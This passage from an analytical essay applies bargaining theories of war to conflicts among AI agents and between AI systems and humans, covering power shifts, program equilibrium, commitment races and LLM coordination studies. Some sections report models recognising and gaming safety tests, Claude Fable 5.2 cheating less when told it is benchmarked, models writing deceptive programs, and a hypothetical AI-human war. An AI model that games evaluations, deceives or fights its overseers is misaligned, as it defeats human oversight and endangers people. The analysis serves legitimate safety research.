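| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, if B can make no binding promise | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Peace, if B binds itself to leave A 0.4 next year | 1.4 | 0.6 |

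A binding promise by B would solve the problem, since both sides prefer the last row to war. Without one, both know that B will offer 0.2 next year. Fearon stresses that the two sides agree completely about their relative strength. A fears the peace it would have to accept next year, not an attack by B. Fearon adds that a rising side may even want to limit its own growth. If B held back so that A still had a 45% chance of winning next year, peace would be worth up to 1.35 to A and B would keep 0.65, which is more than B gets from war.

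The speed of A's decline matters because B can give A at most the whole of this year's prize, which is enough to make up for a slow decline but not a fast one. If A's chance of winning fell half as fast, to 0.5, peace would be worth up to 1.4 to A, and A would accept it. Raising the cost of war helps little, because it makes attacking now less attractive but also reduces how much B must offer A next year. A still attacks unless war costs it at least 0.4.

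Powell proved a more general version, in which bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides could save by not fighting. When a dispute between two patient sides goes on indefinitely and war would permanently destroy a tenth of the prize, a drop of just over 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning in one period is enough to cause war. If war would destroy a fifth, the drop has to exceed 25 points, and if war would destroy half, no drop is large enough. AI agents that fought by hacking each other's systems might leave most of the prize intact, in which case fairly small shifts in power could lead to war.

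It is unclear how often states face shifts of this size. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". Both could be right if the great powers feared a rival's new army or railway rather than its economic growth.

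### War between humans and AI

Goldstein applies the theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with humanity's. The argument doesn't cover much stronger systems, because a side that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain. Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, and calls this a worst-case scenario because war may break out even then.

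Goldstein argues that nobody could easily judge who would win a war between humans and AI systems. No such war has ever been fought, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks. Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and there is no obvious way to turn a score into a chance of victory. AI systems also form plans in ways that people cannot readily inspect, behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations and decide far faster than people do.

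But difficulty in predicting the winner does not cause war by itself, as Goldstein accepts. If each side knows so little that it gives itself an even chance, they can split the prize. For uncertainty to cause war, the two sides have to disagree about their chances, and Goldstein gives three reasons why they might. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put the human chance of victory at 100%. And bluffs may have more effect when there is already so much uncertainty. Only bluffing fits comfortably with the assumption that both sides are rational. Human overconfidence is a bias, and on Harsanyi's view, rational parties with the same evidence would reach the same estimate.

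The argument from power shifts is stronger. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly speed up their own development. Some deals would themselves shift power, by strengthening an AI system that wins the right to improve itself or weakening one that accepts an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift some power.

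That seems too pessimistic. Powell describes Fearon's result that states bargaining over territory that affects their strength can avoid war through a series of small concessions, as long as each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds abruptly. Humans could similarly avoid war by letting AI agents improve themselves in small steps, unless one step produced a sudden new ability.

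### Limits that both sides recognise

Goldstein's last main argument is about focal points, Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that stand out to both sides without discussion. For example, people who win a prize only if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can likewise be an obvious place to stop.

Suppose two sides at war each get 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A focal point can give it that confidence. But many of the usual limits work because each side has something similar to lose, and AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein mentions the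 physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that rivals publish "price lists". An AI version might match each human city to a computing cluster.

A lack of focal points better explains why a war would escalate than why it would start. Fearon considered it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate on peace if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other.

Two AI systems would also have more in common. Both would depend on chips, electricity and data centres, so they could agree not to attack them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether they would recognise the same limits. The study gave more than 20 models questions on which players succeed only by choosing the same answer as someone else. The models often matched or outperformed people, and models from the same family coordinated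 substantially better than mixed groups. They did worse than people where the obvious answer depended on culture, though telling them to pick the most culturally relevant option fixed much of this. More reasoning did not help. One model produced elaborate arguments and then often chose the first option on a shuffled list.

The same study weakens Goldstein's argument a little. Aharon and colleagues paired models with the recorded choices of university students in a board game where two players divide up disks without communicating, and both lose points when they disagree about who gets one. With the small GPT-oss-20B, the students averaged 18.8 points and the model averaged 28.5. With the larger GPT-oss-120B, the students averaged 32.0 and the model again averaged 28.5. Humans and AI systems evidently share some sense of what is obvious, though dividing disks on a board is much easier than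 agreeing on which targets to spare.

Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that it would be hard for them to unite against humanity. If models from different families coordinate less well, it would also be harder for them to avoid war with each other.

Of Goldstein's remaining points, human overconfidence and the differences in bodies and speed matter only when one side is human. The weakness of benchmarks, the lack of past wars and the unpredictability of AI systems in new situations would also affect two AI systems. So would power shifts, and both sides could change quickly.

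### How fast could power shift?

The best recent evidence on how fast AI is improving, summarised by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation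 leads to superintelligence within a year.

Rapid progress doesn't shift power if both sides progress at the same rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. If two equal rivals both become four times as capable in a year, each still has an even chance. If one becomes four times as capable and the other only twice, the slower side's chance falls from 50% to 33%. By Powell's condition, that drop is enough for war between patient rivals if fighting destroys a tenth of the prize.

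Faster progress also makes a lead of a given length more valuable. If capability doubles every year, a side that is six months ahead has a 59% chance of winning. If it doubles every six months, that chance rises to 67%. METR's figures don't measure fighting strength, and they cover one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. Still, shifts in power between AI systems could plausibly take months, while shifts between economies take decades.

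Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why a rising side's promises would be especially hard to believe. They consider rivals' fear that the United States could gain overwhelming power through AI and use it against them. In what they call the power shift problem, a country's restraint today reveals little about what it would do when nobody could resist it, and a penalty that looks large now may be trivial to a much richer country. They also describe a "type shift", in which the country's aims change as its leaders change or as domination comes within reach.

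Fearon's analysis doesn't depend on this second problem, since it assumes that motives never change. The problem could be extreme for AI agents, because a developer can replace a model within months with one that is far more or less cooperative, as Affonso's tests showed. In the two-year example, whether B keeps its promise might therefore depend on a successor model whose preferences neither side has observed.

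Patell and Guest also point out that a rival may doubt whether AI will bring such an advantage at all, in which case the United States has less to prove. In the example, suppose A thinks its chance of winning might stay at 0.7 instead of falling to 0.3. If it stays, A can expect at least 0.6 next year instead of 0.2. A will then attack only if it thinks the fall is more than 75% likely. Uncertainty about future power can therefore prevent a war that a reliable forecast of the fall would cause.

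### Can rivals measure each other's strength?

Uncertainty about present power is more dangerous, at least when one side knows more than the other. A rival can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but not how capable its models are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why a developer may have good reason to keep those capabilities private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Japan had a similar reason in 1904 not to reveal how it planned to beat Russia.

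METR had extensive but not unrestricted access, and much of the hidden evidence still had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If developers can't measure their own progress precisely, both sides share part of the uncertainty. Shared uncertainty is less likely to cause war than a secret, because neither side has anything to bluff about.

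A rival with access to a copy of a model could test it directly, but models increasingly recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse.

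A newer model may react differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that added one sentence to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

These experiments concern how models behave, so they bear more directly on an agent's resolve and honesty than on its strength. They suggest that a rival who rehearsed a crisis with a copy of an agent could be misled, and couldn't easily correct for the error because its direction and size vary between models. The agent's developer is better placed to predict its behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes testing models and also monitoring them during training and deployment, which a rival normally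 can't do.

In human wars, fighting eventually provides much of the missing information. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. If AI agents improved substantially every few months, what a rival learned in one battle could be out of date by the next.

### Would similar systems judge each other better?

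AI agents would plausibly estimate each other's strength better than states do. States have had centuries of practice at this, yet most of the European rulers in Mann's survey who started wars lost them. Two agents built on the same model would interpret the same evidence in much the same way, which would remove one of Goldstein's reasons for disagreement. Each could also predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's position.

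The agents wouldn't have to be right about their chances of winning, because a deal depends more on whether they agree about those chances than on whether they are accurate. In the first example, A's true chance of winning was 0.6 and the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.75 of the prize. If both sides wrongly put A's chance at 0.7, they see a range from 0.6 to 0.85 and can still settle.

Similarity helps less if the shared error is overconfidence, because each side then overestimates its own chances, as models did when Prasad and Nguyen had them debate copies of themselves. Strength also depends on things that two copies may not share, such as computing power, private instructions and access to weapons. An agent that knows its rival's design perfectly may still not know how many copies the rival is running.

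The argument about similar systems also applies only to private information. In the two-year example, even if A and B were copies of one model and agreed on every probability, A would still attack if it knew that B was about to gain control of a much larger data centre.

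## Would new powers to commit and to disclose make the theory obsolete?

In the two-year example, A attacks because B cannot bind itself to leave A 0.4 of the prize next year, although both sides would gain if it could. States rarely have a way to do this, since a treaty binds a later government only as long as that government chooses to keep it. AI agents might have several ways. An agent could show a rival its code or let the rival inspect a copy of it. Two agents could make conditional commitments, or they could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake".

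Game theorists have proved that rational parties with enough power to commit and to disclose can avoid the problems of commitment and private information. But the proofs rest on demanding assumptions, and one cause of conflict would remain.

### A program that reads its opponent

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. As before, if the players are rational and can't commit, both defect.

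In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. A computer runs both programs, and their outputs determine the players' actions. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore examine its rival's text before it acts. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two files match, so both programs cooperate.

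Now suppose A keeps this program and B considers submitting something else.

| B submits | A's program | B's program | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |
| "Always defect" | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |

Any change to B's text makes A's program defect, so B can get at most 1 by switching. The same holds for A, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

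This would also solve Fearon's problem of the surprise attack. In the earlier example, the advantage of striking first left no division that satisfied both sides. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 if both attack at once, which makes war worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Both submit a program that gives A 0.6 of the prize if the other program is identical, and attacks otherwise. If A submits an attacking program instead, B's program reads it before acting and attacks at the same moment, so A gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. If B submits an attacking program, B gets 0.25 instead of 0.4.

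Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. That includes some bad outcomes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that every equilibrium of the original game can be reproduced by a pair of programs that ignore each other, so two players who both submit "always defect" are still in equilibrium.

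### Do the programs have to be identical?

A single extra space in B's file would make A's program defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that avoid this problem by looking for a proof that the other side will cooperate with them. These agents can cooperate with differently written programs, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

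A's choice depends on a proof about B, and B's choice depends on a proof about A, but the two can still cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here S is the statement that both agents cooperate. If a proof of S existed, both agents would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the agents' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S.

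Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) later built on. It cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what that program would do against it. If the probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other for about 20 steps on average before one of the simulations cooperates. Every earlier step copies that move, so both programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects meets cooperation 5% of the time and averages 1.1 points, well below the 2 points from mutual cooperation. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that such programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

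A more practical difficulty is that the behaviour of today's AI agents comes from billions of learned numbers, not from short, readable code. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* finds work on program equilibrium hard to reconcile with recent advances in AI. An agent could instead write a short program and hand the decision over to it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models do this. The resulting programs included cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive ones, so readable code evidently doesn't guarantee honesty. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies, which is less certain than comparing two files.

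### Promises that depend on other promises

Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the action it leads to. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce chooses a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Every pairing has a definite result because each lawyer needs to know only the other's type. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring a tough one or hiring none.

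Kalai and colleagues' theorem also covers disputes that Tennenholtz's programs handle badly. Suppose two sides can each fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. A side that fights alone gets 10, and a side that gives up gets nothing. If the two sides choose independently and with the same probabilities, they do best by giving up three eighths of the time, which gives each about 3.1 on average. A lottery for the prize would give each an average of 5.

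Two sides can hold such a lottery without an outsider. Each commits in secret to 0 or 1. A gets the prize if the numbers match, and B gets it if they differ. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot change the odds. This is Powell's lottery over an indivisible object, with the enforcement that states lack.

### Showing strength without showing a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton extended these results to parties with secrets. In some disputes, a party's ability to prove how strong it is is enough to avoid war. Strong parties will want to prove it, and rivals will then treat silence as a sign of weakness. But the proof may also reveal a vulnerability. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival doesn't guess which, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors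 assessing the country's army would also discover the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up at war.

With conditional disclosure, the country reveals its secrets only to a rival whose program has committed to an agreed settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. The earlier example, in which A gambled on B's hidden cost of war, shows how much this could achieve. A demanded 0.9 of the prize, which B would accept if its cost was high but fight if its cost was low, and there was a 60% chance that it was low. Suppose instead that both sides submit programs that disclose B's cost, give A 0.6 of the prize if that cost is low and 0.8 if it is high, and fight if the other side's program is different.

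| | A's gamble | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Low-cost B | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| High-cost B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chance of war | 60% | 0% |

Everyone does better. A high-cost B would like to pass for a low-cost one but cannot, because the disclosure is verifiable. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about buyers and sellers depends on both sides being able to lie, so it does not apply here. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, with these powers, any efficient outcome is possible in equilibrium if it gives each party at least what it could expect while the others punished it.

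They also suggest how AI agents might do this. Each agent puts a copy of itself into a sealed box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report what each agent's commitments require. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's commitments don't allow, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need an arbitrator, but they do have to trust the box.

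### What the proofs assume

The results depend on conditions that DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves regard as an ideal, which neither human institutions nor current AI systems meet.

- Nobody can break a commitment, and each side can check that the code it has read is the code that will run.
- Whatever an agent discloses is true.
- Each side can understand the other's commitments. Agents that different developers trained separately may not be able to, because the commitments may be implicit in their networks.
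- Both sides start from the same beliefs about how strong each might be, and can use a common source of random numbers.
- The parties are in equilibrium, so each program is the best reply to the one the other side actually submits.

Checking the code may be especially hard. A program that detected it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in reality, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is. That may be harder to hide from a language model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a prompt described its task as part of a benchmark, and it might also behave better in a simulation than outside it.

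Better technology could in principle satisfy every condition except equilibrium, which depends on what the agents believe about each other.

### Two demands that do not fit

Suppose two agents must each commit to a demand for 0.4 or 0.6 of a prize without knowing the other's choice. If the demands add up to no more than the whole prize, each agent gets what it demanded. If both demand 0.6, they fight, and each gets nothing.

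Suppose two agents each make a binding commitment to demand either 0.4 or 0.6 of a disputed good. Demanding 0.4 brings 0.4 for certain. Demanding 0.6 brings 0.6 if the other agent demands 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so it is better for an agent that thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to demand 0.4. If both agents put that chance at 75%, each expects 0.45 from the higher demand. Both make it, and they fight even though neither has a secret about its strength. The binding commitments cause this war, because two agents that could still change their minds would settle.

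Efficient equilibria exist here, as the theorems guarantee. In one, A demands 0.6 and B demands 0.4. In another, A demands 0.4 and B demands 0.6. But each side prefers a different equilibrium, and the theorems don't determine which one they should expect. Clifton therefore argues that better powers to commit and disclose would not prevent incompatible commitments.

The danger depends on how bad a fight would be, because milder conflicts make aggressive demands more tempting. If each side lost the equivalent of the whole prize by fighting, an agent would have to be at least 87.5% sure of the other's restraint before it demanded 0.6 of the prize. If a fight were worth 0.3 of the prize to each side, any confidence above one third would be enough.

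As with tough delegates, an agent that commits first and visibly has the advantage, because the other's best response is then to demand 0.4. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit quickly, possibly before thinking about what the other is likely to do. Writers on AI conflict call this the commitment races problem.

A can defend itself against an early demand by not learning what B demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains that B wants to make an early demand only if it expects the demand to influence A. So A may block incoming information until it can make the commitment it wants. B may do the same, and then both commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

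### Why not look first?

In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, Anthony DiGiovanni argues against a seemingly easy solution for agents that can read each other's programs, which is to read first and then demand something compatible.

Suppose B can look up A's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. A can foresee that if B looks, it probably means to adapt to what it finds, so A does well to add a clause that demands more from any rival that has looked. In the example, if B looks, A demands 0.6 and B gets 0.4. If B thinks A is 75% likely to demand only 0.4 from a rival that hasn't looked, B can expect 0.45 by demanding 0.6 without looking, so it chooses not to look. A may reason in the same way, in which case both demand 0.6 and they fight.

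B could instead write a program that starts by demanding 0.6 and backs down if the demands clash. But A can add another clause that demands more from any program that would back down.

Another hope is that rational agents will reason alike. Two exact copies with the same information can expect to make the same demand. Since two demands of 0.6 would bring them nothing, each should demand 0.4. DiGiovanni doubts that this extends to rational agents in general. Two agents may follow the same theory of rational choice and still model the dispute differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. More plausibly, agents fall into several clusters of similar agents, and each can predict others in its own cluster but not those outside it.

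DiGiovanni concludes that we should not expect AI bargainers to play an equilibrium. To reach one, they would need to learn a good deal about each other's strategies, and on this argument they have a reason not to. They might learn it from experience anyway, and formal results show that rational players can learn to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that an agent's past disputes may have had much lower stakes, and that the agent has probably changed its views of others since then.

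The argument is a convincing reason not to take coordination for granted, which is all DiGiovanni claims, but it does not show that miscoordination is likely. If B thought A only 60% likely to show restraint, it would expect 0.36 from the blind demand and would rather look and take 0.4. The worse the possible war, the more confident B must be to refuse to look. So the incentive not to look is weakest in the disputes where a mistake would do the most harm, unless the agents are also overconfident about each other's restraint.

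### A second agreement for when the first one fails

Another response is to accept that demands will sometimes clash and to make the clashes less harmful. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave nobody worse off, whatever programs they would otherwise have used, and leave somebody better off in at least one case.

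They construct these changes through renegotiation. Each agent keeps its original program but adds a clause for cases where the original programs would lead to conflict. If both agents have suitable clauses, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. In the example, two agents that had each demanded 0.6 might each take 0.4 and leave 0.2 unclaimed, which is wasteful but much better than getting nothing. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise the main result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*: if everyone adopts such strategies, each party gets at least as much as in the peaceful deal it likes least (here 0.4), even if the parties disagree about what is fair.

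Such a safety net tempts agents to demand more. If a clash gives each agent 0.4 instead of nothing, demanding 0.6 is never worse than demanding 0.4. Two agents that would have settled on 0.6 and 0.4 might now both demand 0.6 and end up with 0.4 each, leaving one of them 0.2 worse off. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* therefore describes the idea as reducing the costs of conflict while committing to bargain as if those costs had not changed.

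Renegotiation programs can enforce part of that commitment. They refuse to renegotiate with a program that demands more from them than it would have demanded from the original program, so a clause like A's, aimed at rivals that back down, would disqualify A from renegotiation. But if a rival demands 0.6 from everybody, others can't tell from its program whether the rival would have demanded less without the safety net.

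Clifton mentions a related proposal called surrogate goals. Developers would train an AI to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against the things its overseers value. A rival could then bargain just as effectively with the harmless threat, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried it out.

None of this helps agents that have already committed to a demand without leaving room to renegotiate. In a commitment race, the agents that commit earliest are also the least likely to have thought of leaving that room.

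### Do language models use such powers?

The most direct test so far is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had language models play four dilemma games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each model was told to maximise its own points, and the study compared several arrangements that in theory make cooperation rational. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

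With a contract, the players agree on payments that depend on what each does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they could agree that a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then gets 1 instead of 3, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator plays on behalf of those who delegate to it, and can act like the flexible lawyer, cooperating only if everyone has delegated. In the table, 0% is what the models would earn if all defected, and 100% is what they would earn if all cooperated.

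| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with their partners' histories included | 23% |
| New partners each round, with their own history only | 32% |
| The same partner each round | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The more capable models made better use of these powers. With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini earned 85–87%, while GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate, earned 24%. The models also bargained differently over contracts. Gemini 3 Flash earned more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude, which was sometimes too generous, earned 56%. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most, earnings rose to almost 100% with contracts, mediators or a regular partner, and fell to 2% without any of these arrangements.

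This is good evidence that capable models will use a power to commit if given one. It is much weaker evidence about two rivals without a common authority, because the experimenters enforced the contracts, as a court would. The players also voted on the proposals and adopted a single winner, with ties broken at random, so they could never make incompatible commitments. A fairer test of DiGiovanni's worry would let each model bind itself separately and choose whether to look at the other's commitment first.

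Still, one result supports that worry. Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediators, a regular partner and the fuller kind of history can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, yet the results for these four ranged from 23% to 80%. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of them. Knowing that a good equilibrium exists evidently doesn't help much in predicting whether a mixed group of agents will reach it.

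Other researchers are trying to do without readable code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code, and instead trains them to make commitments voluntarily. This approach is closer to how learned systems work, but something must still hold the agents to their commitments.

### Does this replace Fearon's theory?

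If AI agents could disclose and commit at will, Fearon's theory would predict that wars caused by private information and commitment problems would become rare. If they did become rare, the theory's prediction would be correct. The new results mostly specify more exactly which powers agents would need.

New powers to commit and to disclose change which causes of war are left to explain. Fearon could set failures of coordination aside because two governments can keep talking. Agents that can bind themselves irrevocably, before checking what the other side has committed to, may have no chance to renegotiate. Among such agents, incompatible commitments could become the main cause of war. To predict these wars, we would need to know what the agents believe about each other's plans as well as each other's strength.

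So this extends the theory more than it replaces it. The bargaining range still shows what the agents lose by fighting, and their decision to demand 0.6 is the same kind of gamble that A made about B's hidden cost. DiGiovanni rejects equilibrium as a prediction but cites Fearon's analysis of that gamble as a good example of how to reason about conflict. Theorists might have to stop treating the game's equilibrium as a forecast.

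### If the power to harm comes first

These arguments concern agents that already have the new powers, but Clifton warns that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design trustworthy successors or examine a rival's inner workings. Until then, they might be little better than humans at solving information and commitment problems. An agent that could make itself more transparent might also delay doing so if the work would take long enough for a rival to get ahead. And some secrets may never be easy to share, such as a very complex system's willingness to fight, which might depend on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

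Partial progress could make matters worse, because agents that learn to make credible threats before they learn to make compatible ones may threaten more often and carry out more of their threats.

The order also matters in the two-year example. B is willing to bind itself this year, while A can still attack and win with probability 0.7. If the means to do so arrive only next year, B will be the stronger side and will have no reason to use them. A can foresee this, so the prospect of better commitments later does not stop A from attacking now.
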